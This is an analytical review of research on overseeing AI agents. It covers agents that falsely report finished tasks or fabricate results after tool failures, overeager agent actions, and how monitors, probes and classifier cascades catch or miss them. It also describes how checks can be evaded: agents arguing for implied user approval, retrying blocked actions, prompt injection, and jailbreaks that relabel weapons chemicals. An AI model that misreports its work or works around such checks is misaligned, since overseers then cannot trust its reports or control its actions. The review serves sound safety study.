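Agents often report that they have finished a task when they have not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. The agents worked for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and a program compared the company's final records with the correct result. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations, and in 616 of these they told the customer that the job was done. For example, an agent might announce a refund that was not in the database.

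Nearly half of the airline and shop failures were false successes, but only 3% of the telephone failures were. The simulated telephone customers could check the result themselves, which may have prevented false reports, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

Advani then showed five language models about 95 false successes and 105 real ones and asked them whether the agent had completed each task. The table gives the AUC, where guessing scores 0.5.

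| What the judge received or had to do | Average AUC | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole conversation | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Check five criteria first | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Go through the conversation turn by turn | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Read it without the agent's closing message | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Read only the user's requests and the tools' results | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Judges that went through the conversation step by step did no better than those that just read it, and the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Giving the judges the full task specification also made little difference, so the problem was not that they misunderstood what the user wanted. With samples of this size, each judge's AUC could be off by about 0.08. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may do better.

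Advani's explanation is that the judges trusted the agent's confident language. When an agent had failed but used words that suggested success, the judges rated the task 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when the agent admitted failure. The slight improvement after removing the closing message fits this explanation. People judging whether a speaker is lying face a similar difficulty, because an account can sound right whether or not it is true.

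The agents' own reasoning could mislead a monitor in the same way, by giving it a longer argument for the wrong conclusion. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, had the highest rate of false success, at 79% of its failures. Its chains of thought contained arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

A second experiment, on agents that use personal apps, is less informative than it appears. Every run in the sample had failed, and the AUC measured whether judges could tell false reports of success from honest reports of failure. The judges' best AUC was 0.54, which Advani counts as another failure by the judges. But a judge that correctly rated every task as incomplete, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5.

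Simple text classifiers did much better on the customer-service conversations. These classifiers weigh words and pairs of words, without any reasoning. Their AUC was about 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks outside their training data, but fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when they were trained on the airline conversations and tested on the shop conversations, or the reverse. With 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new setting, it recovered to about 0.8.

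Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of conversations, a classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. These figures are not comparable because false successes are much more common in the judge's sample. Their share of a sample equals the flagged share times precision, divided by recall. That gives 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or 7%, for the classifier and 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or 45%, for the judge. By flagging 10% of its sample, the judge could find at most 22% of the false successes. If scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.64 would give the judge a recall of about 21% at the classifier's 7% base rate. The classifier would still find more than three times as many false successes, but not the five or six times as many that the reported figures suggest.

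What such classifiers learn is also uncertain. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, point out that failed runs tend to be longer, so a classifier can do well without recognizing any mistake. When the task was to name the step where a run went wrong, a rule that always chose the last step matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time. On failures where the researchers could confirm the decisive step by replaying the run, the rule did little better than chance, so its high scores had mostly reflected how people wrote the labels.

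### Checking the claim against the records

Agents make false reports more often when a tool fails without making the failure obvious. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents stated a result they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the failure was explicit in the tool's reply. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6% to 26% of runs with faulty tools ended in a confident fabrication. This rose to 38% when the tool returned partial data, whereas agents usually reported honestly after an outright denial. They typically accepted the bad data as soon as they saw it.

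This is why a monitor can read every step of such a run and find nothing wrong. The agent's conclusion follows from what the tool returned, and the error is in the data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* therefore tests a monitor that checks the agent's claims against the structured output of its tools and prompts the agent to correct any unsupported ones. Agents with this monitor fabricated less and recovered correctly more often.

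Better instructions can also prevent many false reports, leaving fewer for a monitor to find. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, adding one sentence that named a failure state cut dishonest reports roughly tenfold and left a marker in the output that a simple text search can detect. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that ties an agent's claims to the evidence it has, using 100 tasks that each included a fixed tool failure. Agents under this policy made far fewer unsupported claims and still gave useful replies.

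## Direct comparisons of fast and reasoned judgment on the same cases

Researchers usually test probes and reasoning monitors on different cases, so the published scores do not show which style of judgment is better. Testing both on the same cases is fairer, but the two may still differ in their inputs and in how many labeled examples they have learned from, and either difference could determine the result. The cleanest experiments test the same model with and without reasoning before its verdict, and keep everything else the same.

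### One model with reasoning on and off

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment at Apple on two tasks: judging whether a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply was unsafe, and judging whether an answer contained a hallucination, meaning a claim that went beyond or contradicted the documents supplied with the question. A model gave its label immediately with reasoning off, and wrote out its reasoning first with reasoning on. The score was the probability the model then gave to the bad label, such as "unsafe".

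One of the models was a version of Llama 3 8B that the researchers had trained as a safety classifier, using about 127,000 examples with written reasoning. Its averages across nine datasets were as follows:

| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Recall at 5% false positives | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 13.8% | 40.0% |
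| Recall at 0.1% false positives | 3.7% | 19.8% |

Reasoning raised accuracy by almost four points, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the classifier caught only about a third as many unsafe messages with reasoning as without it. Accuracy was measured at a default threshold, at which the classifier flags a message if "unsafe" is more likely than "safe". The AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, was lower with reasoning, so much of the gain in accuracy probably came from a better-placed threshold. On one dataset from OpenAI, reasoning raised accuracy from 67% to 81% but lowered the AUC from 0.950 to 0.921. Moving the fast classifier's threshold might have raised accuracy as much without reasoning.

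Reasoning lowered recall by different amounts in different models. Before the safety training, the same Llama model caught 29.5% of unsafe messages with reasoning and 31.8% without it, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The large gap appeared only after the model had trained on written reasoning. But QwQ-32B, a model built to reason, caught 8.1% with reasoning and 31.7% without it, even though the researchers had given it no safety training.

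### Confidence rises even when the verdict is wrong

To find out why recall fell, Chegini and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after each token and asked for the label at that point. In one case, the model's probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. The average probability across harmless messages that models wrongly flagged also rose steadily during the reasoning and approached certainty. Some rise was inevitable because they had selected cases that ended in a flag, but the average could have stopped at 60% or 70%. With reasoning off, wrong verdicts more often had middling probabilities.

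A threshold can't separate right verdicts from wrong ones if both have scores close to 1. Suppose that after reasoning, 770 of 1,000 unsafe messages and 150 of 1,000 harmless ones score near 1, which is close to the trained classifier's actual flagging rates. At a false-positive rate of 1%, only ten of the 150 harmless messages can be above the threshold. If the order of scores within this group were random, the same fraction of the unsafe messages would be above it, about 51 of the 770, and recall would be about 5%. The classifier's actual recall was 13.8%, so the tiny differences between its highest scores contained only a little information.

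Chegini and colleagues told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. On a dataset of real chatbot conversations, this raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The models still did better overall without reasoning, though by a smaller margin.

### Why a single threshold misleads

The results for hallucinations show how much the comparison depends on the threshold. The table gives QwQ-32B's average recall on six datasets, with d′ calculated from each pair of rates.

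| False-positive rate | Recall, reasoning on | Recall, reasoning off | d′, on | d′, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.2% | 51.8% | 2.05 | 2.37 |
| 3% | 62.0% | 61.6% | 2.19 | 2.18 |
| 5% | 69.1% | 65.6% | 2.14 | 2.05 |
| 15% | 84.8% | 77.4% | 2.06 | 1.79 |

With reasoning, the model is worse at recognizing hallucinations at 1% but better at 15%, so testing at only one of these thresholds would be misleading. Without reasoning, d′ falls from 2.37 to 1.79 as the threshold becomes more lenient, whereas it would stay constant if the scores followed two equally wide bell curves. Predicting recall at 1% from the d′ at 15% would give about 30%, but actual recall was 52%.

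The earlier estimate of 59% recall for Claude Code's one-word check at a stricter threshold used the same kind of extrapolation. If the check's scores behave like QwQ-32B's scores without reasoning, its true recall at that threshold would be higher than 59%, and the reasoning stage would contribute less than estimated. Only measuring recall at the stricter threshold could show whether this is the case.

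For an overseer of rare misbehavior, the top row matters most, because false alarms already far outnumber real ones at a rate of 1%.

### Cases that require working something out

On one dataset, CovidQA, reasoning helped even at a strict threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Chegini and colleagues point out that the model's false-positive rate was already low at the default threshold (2.4%), so a stricter threshold did not have to exclude many confident errors. Two other reasoning models showed a similar advantage on the same dataset. Two models that other researchers had trained specifically to detect hallucinations did not. The smaller one caught 57.4% with reasoning and 68.8% without it. Training on labeled cases may have taught these models to recognize hallucinations that other models need reasoning to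 detect.

Reasoning also helped on DROP, a dataset of questions that require steps such as counting or comparing facts in a passage. It raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 55%, barely better than guessing, to 80%. On financial questions, accuracy rose from 60% to 90%. But reasoning did not make the model's most confident verdicts reliable. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the model caught only 6% to 7% of the hallucinations in DROP with or without reasoning.

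Averaging the scores from the two modes can help because each gets different cases wrong. On CovidQA, the average of QwQ-32B's two scores caught 79.2% of hallucinations, more than either score caught alone. On the safety datasets, the gains were small or absent. Three of five models without special safety training had higher recall with the averaged score than with either mode, by at most 1.3 percentage points, while the other two did worse than with reasoning off. Averaging also saves no computation, since the model has to reason about every case.

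All these scores come from the probability of the label, which a builder can't always see. The reasoning monitors in the previous section mostly wrote their scores as text. When QwQ-32B wrote down its confidence in its safety verdicts, reasoning raised its recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 10.0% to 15.5%. When the scores came from label probabilities with the same prompts, reasoning lowered recall from 30.6% to 16.8%. The warning against reasoning therefore applies mainly to builders who can use label probabilities. For those who can't, the bigger problem is that written scores are too coarse, and on several datasets their recall was zero at that false-positive rate.

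The results also depend on the wording of the prompt. QwQ-32B's average recall with reasoning was 8.1% under the main prompt but 16.8% under the one that also asked for a confidence rating. No single figure from these experiments can therefore be taken as a measure of how much reasoning lowers recall in general.

### The same training with the reasoning removed

Chegini and colleagues switched reasoning off in models that had learned to use it. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, instead trained two versions of the same small Llama model on the same 127,465 examples, one to write reasoning before its verdict and the other to give only the verdict. Reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy. Across 13 public tests of harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals, the average F1 score was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without it.

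Na argues that the reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the model has already reached. When Na had a reasoning classifier reason about each message several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed in only about 5% of cases. This is weak evidence, because a model that reliably worked out the right answer would also reach the same verdict each time. A probe of the model's activations provides better evidence. Its confidence that a message was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and just before the verdict. Confidence rose in the experiments by Chegini and colleagues, but they measured the probability of the label and followed only wrongly flagged messages, so the two results are not directly comparable.

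At a false-positive rate of 1%, Na's best classifier without reasoning caught 44.8% of harmful cases, while a reasoning classifier caught 10.1%. This comparison is less controlled because the two used different kinds of network, but it fits the explanation that reasoning pushes scores to the extremes. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of the scores from a reasoning classifier for images and text were at zero or one, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold.

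Na suggests that current tests may be too easy for reasoning to improve scores, and expects reasoning to help when a verdict depends on combining several rules or looking something up. The results on DROP support this. Judging an agent's action is often closer to DROP than to spotting a harmful message, because the monitor has to compare the user's request with what the action would do. Equal scores with and without reasoning on short messages are therefore little reason to expect equal scores on long records of an agent's work.

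### Students, GPT-4.1 and a probe

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) compared how well people, language models and probes could predict whether a reasoning model would answer a harmful request safely, usually by refusing. They tested open models that had become less safe after further training on mathematics and science. Each overseer received the request and the model's chain of thought. Prediction was difficult because the chain of thought could contain signs of both a safe and an unsafe answer. In one example, a model noted that a request was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave the instructions anyway.

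Seven graduate students in computer science judged 60 cases. Some had 100 labeled examples to study first, and the others had only the instructions. A probe trained on the same 100 examples had a higher F1 score than either group of students. It also beat GPT-4.1, even when GPT-4.1 had those examples in its prompt.

| | With labeled examples | Without labeled examples |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 0.57 ± 0.11 |
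| Accuracy | 76% | 78% |
| Agreement between students (κ) | 0.29 | 0.50 |

Here κ is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. Students with the examples did slightly worse, but the difference in accuracy was about one case in 60, and each group had only three or four people. These students gained nothing obvious from the examples, but the study does not show that examples are harmful. Neither group did well. About 27% of the answers in the full dataset were safe, so if the sample was similar, someone who always predicted "unsafe" would have been right 73% of the time.

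The drop in agreement is more informative. In interviews, students said they relied on the length of the chain of thought or on words such as "illegal", and found that these did not consistently match the outcome. Each student may have drawn a different false lesson from the examples, which would explain why their verdicts diverged. The students also had little chance to learn properly. One estimated that studying the 100 examples would take at least 12 hours, and another found them "intuitive enough" and never went back to them. Kahneman and Klein also consider practice with prompt feedback necessary for reliable intuition, and reading a stack of answers does not provide it.

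The probe had an advantage besides its training, because it read the model's activations while everyone else read text. Chan and colleagues tested the importance of this on a larger set of cases by training a text classifier as well. The F1 scores, here on a scale of 100, were as follows for one model and three sets of harmful requests:

| Overseer | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
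| GPT-4.1-nano, reading text | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Trained classifier, reading text | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| Trained probe, reading activations | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

If training alone explained the probe's success, the trained text classifier should have done about as well. Its failure suggests that the activations contained information the text did not. This is plausible because the probe reads the model's state just before the answer begins, when the model may already be set to refuse or comply. However, the text classifier was a much larger network trained on a few hundred requests, and may have memorized details instead of learning the signs that mattered.

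The probe's lead was smaller for other models. For one based on Llama, the probe had an F1 score of 58.0, compared with 52.4 for the best classifier of harmful text, but the text classifier did better on a measure that does not depend on a threshold. Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues' *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* later found that probes using only the last token did little better than chance at predicting a reasoning model's behavior, while taking the maximum over tokens gave an AUC of up to 0.95. Chan's probes worked well using the last token of each sentence, so success seems to depend on details that nobody yet understands.

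Chan and colleagues also found that the probe's F1 score rose from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. The outcome was partly predictable from the start, but the later reasoning added information. An overseer who uses such a probe to stop a harmful answer early has to accept more mistakes than one who waits for the reasoning to finish.

### Nine predictions from a chain of thought

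In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks that require an overseer to learn something from a model's reasoning. They compared GPT-5.2, which reasoned before answering, with simpler methods, which for most tasks were three kinds of trained probe and a classifier based on word frequencies. The methods without a language model beat GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks. The results below are for material that differed from the training data.

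| What the overseer had to predict or identify | Result on unfamiliar material |
|---|---|
| Whether the model will stop reasoning soon | Probes far ahead of GPT-5.2 |
| Whether Gemma, told repeatedly that it is wrong, will issue a command to delete itself | Two kinds of probe ahead, but AUCs similar |
| Whether the reasoning will raise or lower the confidence the model later reports | All methods near or below chance |
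| Whether a user's opinion swayed the answer | Word counting held up best |
| Whether a professor's hint swayed the answer | One kind of probe ahead |
| Whether the answer is unusual for this model | Most methods near chance |
| Whether the reasoning is unusually long for the question | GPT-5.2 and one kind of probe did best |
| How undecided the model is partway through | All methods worse than guessing the average |
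| Which sentences a shortened version should keep | No method did well |

Ivanova and colleagues looked for tasks on which GPT-5.2 does badly, because they wanted to encourage better methods. The probes' wins on six of the nine tasks therefore do not show that quick recognition generally beats deliberation, or how often probes would win on ordinary tasks. The researchers add that most of the nine tasks do not resemble real monitoring, where language models already do well.

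The overseers also had very different preparation. To predict when a model would stop reasoning, the trained methods learned from 46,160 labeled examples, while GPT-5.2 had a task description and at most a handful of examples. The model was about to stop in half the test cases, but GPT-5.2 predicted a stop in 93% to 100% of all cases, depending on the prompt. Nobody had shown GPT-5.2 how often models like this one appear to finish and then recheck their answer. On Gemma's self-deletion, GPT-5.2 ranked the cases about as well as the probes but did worse overall because its threshold was in the wrong place.

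Word counting provides the best test of why the trained methods won. It has no access to activations, so it has no information about a case that GPT-5.2 lacks, and it cannot follow an argument. Yet it scored higher on average across the seven main tasks than any version of GPT-5.2. Its advantage must come from the labeled examples. The same explanation fits the success of Advani's word-based classifiers on customer-service conversations.

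The comparison also doesn't include GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off, so it can't show whether reasoning helped or hurt. To separate the effect of training from the effect of reasoning, an experiment would train one model on the labeled examples with reasoning and another without it. Na did this for safety classification and found no difference in accuracy. That result and the success of word counting make training on labeled examples a better explanation for the six wins than speed.

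What a method learns from practice may not apply elsewhere. The trained methods learned to predict a model's later confidence from 286 examples about ethical dilemmas. They did better than GPT-5.2 on new dilemmas but failed almost completely on mathematical puzzles, where GPT-5.2's performance declined less. For an unfamiliar kind of misbehavior, the only available overseer may be one that can follow a written description.

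Some of the apparent skill may also come from shortcuts. When the task was to detect whether a user's opinion had swayed the model, a simple measure of the model's indecision had an AUC of 0.83 on unfamiliar material. A probe could therefore score well by detecting indecision instead of flattery.

### Judgments that suffer from being put into words

Psychologists have known for decades that explaining a judgment can make it worse. In an experiment by Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler, people watched a 30-second video of a bank robbery and later tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs. Those who described his face first did worse, an effect called verbal overshadowing. *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* notes that people who get this wrong typically choose the wrong face instead of saying the robber is not there.

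*No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect* reports that 23 laboratories repeated the experiment and their combined results confirmed the effect. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the effect was near its original size with the original timing but much smaller when people described the robber immediately after the video.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested language models with and without a chain of thought on six kinds of task on which deliberation makes people worse. The models did significantly worse with a chain of thought on three: learning hidden statistical patterns, recognizing images, and learning categories that have exceptions. In a typical pattern task, a participant sees strings of letters that follow an unstated grammar, then judges whether new strings follow it. Deliberation probably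 hurts because a written rule captures only a few of the regularities that a quick impression can use.

Only half of the tasks showed the effect, so human experiments are an unreliable guide to where reasoning will harm a model. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) later examined whether reasoning affects models on tests of unconscious bias as it does on the pattern tasks, and found only a partial match.

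Extended reasoning can still make newer models' answers worse. In *BrainBench* (2026), it helped models understand what a speaker meant in a social situation, but on some trick questions about wording or everyday physics it led them to abandon a correct first answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with more failures on questions about what other people know or believe. Hard questions could cause both the longer reasoning and the failures, as they probably did in Staal's study of medical residents. But limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the failures, so some of the harm seems to come from the extra reasoning.

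None of these experiments tested someone overseeing an AI agent. The closest involved experienced readers of machine-written text, who used signs they had not managed to write down. Where an overseer's skill depends on many such small signs, it makes sense to record a rating before asking for an explanation. If explaining the rating changes it, the organization can compare both ratings with the eventual outcome and learn which to trust for that kind of case.

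## Deployed systems that combine the two

A company that runs AI agents can use both quick and reasoned judgment to oversee them. The rule for combining the two verdicts determines which errors the whole system makes.

### How the combining rule changes the errors

In a cascade, the second judge examines only the cases that the first one flagged, so a case must be flagged twice. The rates multiply:

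recall = R₁ × R₂

false-positive rate = F₁ × F₂

R₁ and F₁ are the first judge's recall and false-positive rate. R₂ and F₂ are the second judge's rates on the cases that reach it, which may be harder than average. Since no rate can exceed 1, adding a second judge can lower recall and the false-positive rate but cannot raise either. The second judge cannot catch a dangerous action that the first judge let through.

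Other rules behave differently. Suppose two judges each have 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 90% | 10% |
| Flag only if both do (cascade) | 81% | 1% |
| Flag if either does | 99% | 19% |
| Flag if the average score is high | 96.5% | 3.5% |

The last row assumes that the scores follow bell curves and that the threshold is midway between the peaks. Raising the threshold until the false-positive rate was 1% would leave recall at about 90%, compared with the cascade's 81%. Averaging does better because it uses each judge's confidence, which a yes-or-no verdict discards.

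All these gains depend on the judges making different mistakes. If they always gave the same scores, every row would show 90% and 10%. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, for example, blocking a command whenever either the person or the automated check flagged it would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone.

A cascade costs less than averaging both judges' scores on every case, because the second judge runs only on the cases the first passes on. If the first judge costs c₁ per case, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of cases, the average cost per case is c₁ + e × c₂, compared with c₁ + c₂ for averaging. Because a flag from the first judge does no harm by itself, the builder can set the first threshold low enough to miss very little and leave the second judge to remove the false alarms.

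### Claude Code's two-stage check

The automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode is a cascade in which one language model classifies each action it checks twice, first in a single word and then after reasoning. The first stage has an instruction to "err on the side of blocking," and the second can reuse most of the computation from the first. The check covers riskier steps, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The agent can read and search files without a check, and it can edit files inside the project unchecked because the user can review those edits later.

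Anthropic measured the false-positive rates, 8.5% for the one-word stage and 0.4% with reasoning added, on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. Together with the miss rates of 6.6% and 17%, they give these numbers of actions:

| | Per 10,000 ordinary actions | Per 100 overeager actions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the one-word stage | 850 | 93 |
| Released by the reasoning stage | 810 | 10 |
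| Blocked in the end | 40 | 83 |

The reasoning stage released about 95% of the ordinary actions that reached it, but also about 11% of the overeager ones. The value of this tradeoff depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the reasoning stage prevents nearly 8,000 needless blocks for each dangerous action it releases. At that rate, the stage is worth using unless releasing a dangerous action is more than about 8,000 times as harmful as blocking an ordinary one.

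The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the "ten per 100" that reasoning released amounts to five or six real cases, and the rise in d′ from about 2.9 to 3.6 is uncertain. A larger test, with 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company, found a similar rise in d′, from about 3.5 to 4.2, while misses increased from 1.8% to 5.7%. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, although the cases were artificial and the calculation again assumes bell curves.

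When the system blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and usually finds a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system escalates to the user, or stops the agent if no user is present. The reasoning stage makes long unattended sessions practical. An agent doing only harmless work would reach 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions on average with the one-word stage alone, compared with about 5,000 with both stages.

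Letting the agent try again also gives a persistent agent more chances to get a dangerous action past the check. If the check missed each dangerous action 17% of the time, independently of the others, an agent that attempted three different ones would get at least one through 43% of the time.

### Mistaking weak evidence for consent

Anthropic found that, for most of the dangerous actions that got through, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes) does not authorize a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, the check treated the user's approval of an earlier action as permission for a similar one.

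Lambe's medical students made a similar mistake when they listed the correct diagnosis and then chose another. More reasoning gives a monitor more chances to find an innocent explanation, and a request vaguely related to the action can seem like one. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the instructions, but every change made the monitor worse overall.

The reasoning may not explain all the extra misses. The first stage is told to prefer blocking and the second to reason carefully, so they differ in caution as well as style. To separate the effects, Anthropic would have to test a reasoning stage that is also told to prefer blocking.

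Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what the check reads, because an agent could argue that the user "implicitly approved" an action or that a file definitely belonged to it. Such an argument can mislead the check even if the agent sincerely believes it. Adding the agent's messages and the results of its tools made the check worse at catching overeager actions. The check missed the fewest overeager actions when the user's messages were removed too, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The final version therefore reads the user's messages and the agent's actions.

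Withholding tool results also makes some actions harder to check. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the check cannot tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Anthropic accepts this because web pages and files can contain prompt injections. A separate probe scans that material and adds a warning for the agent when it finds a likely attack. Anthropic reports that in an independent test of 72 such attacks, each tried ten times, none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models without auto mode, so the test is weak evidence of how much the extra protection contributes.

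Delegation from one agent to another can also distort evidence of consent. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so everything the second agent does can look authorized. The check therefore examines the instruction when the first agent issues it, while the check can still compare it with what the user asked for.

Giving the check more facts seems to have worked better than rewording its instructions. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the check more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the improved check caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.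 Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvements also included new rules about handling data, so the extra facts may not account for all of the gain.

For some actions, Anthropic no longer has the check evaluate user consent. The check should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user requests it. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command manually. The rule will block some legitimate requests, but it prevents faulty reasoning about consent from leading to approval.

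### Why reasoning did worse in Apple's tests

In auto mode, reasoning cut false alarms by a factor of about 20 and kept most of the recall. Apple's *Reasoning's Razor* found that reasoning sharply reduced recall at low false-positive rates. Much of the difference comes from how each system used reasoning.

Apple's researchers ranked every case by a single score, and reasoning pushed that score close to certainty whether the verdict was right or wrong. The reasoning stage in auto mode only has to answer yes or no. The one-word stage before it clears 91.5% of ordinary actions, so even if the reasoning stage wrongly blocks nearly 5% of the ordinary actions it reads, the overall false-positive rate is only 0.4%.

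The Apple figures allow an estimate of how a cascade would have performed. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the trained safety classifier caught 62.6% of unsafe messages without reasoning. With reasoning, at its default threshold, it flagged about 77% of unsafe messages and 15% of harmless ones. If the two versions made independent mistakes, running the reasoning version second would give a recall of about 48% (0.626 × 0.77) and a false-positive rate of about 0.75% (0.05 × 0.15). At a false-positive rate of 1%, the version without reasoning caught only 40% when used alone, and the reasoning version caught 13.8%. In practice, two versions of the same model would share many mistakes, so the cascade might gain little or nothing. Still, a reasoning monitor that ranks the full set of cases poorly can be useful as a second stage.

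The tasks also differ, since checking a command against a request is more like answering the document questions where reasoning helped than like recognizing an unsafe message.

A third possibility is that reasoning contributed less to auto mode than it appears to. Apple compared the two styles at the same false-positive rate, but Anthropic reports results for the one-word stage only at a false-positive rate of 8.5%. If that stage could catch 83% of overeager actions with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the reasoning stage would add nothing to accuracy. Anthropic could check this by recording the probability the model assigns to "yes" and testing the one-word stage at a stricter threshold.

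### A probe followed by a stronger classifier

Anthropic uses another cascade to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It guards against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards, so it checks conversations with users rather than whether an agent has exceeded its instructions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

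A linear probe reads activations from all the model's layers while the model processes the conversation and writes its reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the text of the conversation. This classifier is a version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 with extra training for the task. The system then combines the two judgments:

z = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier)

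Each z is the total a classifier computes before converting it into a probability. Suppose the system refuses when the combined z is above 0, and the probe's z is 2. If the classifier's z is −1, the combined z is 0.65 and the system refuses, although the classifier alone would have allowed the conversation. If the classifier's z is −3, the combined z is −0.25 and the conversation continues. In auto mode, by contrast, the second verdict replaces the first. The weapons system is still a cascade at its first step, because the classifier receives only the conversations that the probe flags.

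Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the probe's readings to Claude's "gut intuitions." The second stage is another trained classifier that produces a score without a written analysis, so both stages are much closer to intuition than to deliberation. The system is good evidence for combining two different classifiers, but it doesn't show whether reasoning helps.

The probe and the Haiku classifier differ because the probe reads activations and the classifier reads text. On about 7,000 conversations from earlier jailbreak tests, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the scores of two text classifiers did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the same conversations they tested on, which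 favors the combination, but equal weights did almost as well. The probe alone nearly matched the Haiku classifier against attacks, though it flagged more harmless science questions.

Reading the user's messages and the model's reply together also helps. Attackers had persuaded models to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings," which made a reply look harmless to a classifier that read nothing else. The researchers compared four designs, with the following results:

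| Design | Relative compute cost | Serious weaknesses found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

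A serious weakness here is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

The cost formula accounts for most of the compute saved in the last row. In the third design, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of conversations, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055, an eighth as much. Anthropic puts the additional compute at roughly 1% of that needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

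The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Anthropic emphasizes that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05% with the final one, but a more recent version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%, and the two designs without a probe refused less than the final system. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic and may include some correct refusals. The second stage still clearly prevents many refusals, since in a million conversations the probe would send about 55,000 to the second stage and the system would refuse about 500.

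The claim of greater resistance to attack is also uncertain. If the testers had found serious weaknesses at the same rate as in the third design, they would have found one or two in 198,000 attempts, so finding one does not show that the probe made the system harder to break. The result does suggest that the system became much cheaper without becoming much easier to attack.

Google DeepMind has tested a similar combination on requests for help with cyberattacks. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* notes that DeepMind's probes read only the user's input, through one middle layer of the model, and that known jailbreaks succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method tested. Neither company's study covers a model that has learned during training to evade its probe.

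### OpenAI's review of its own agents

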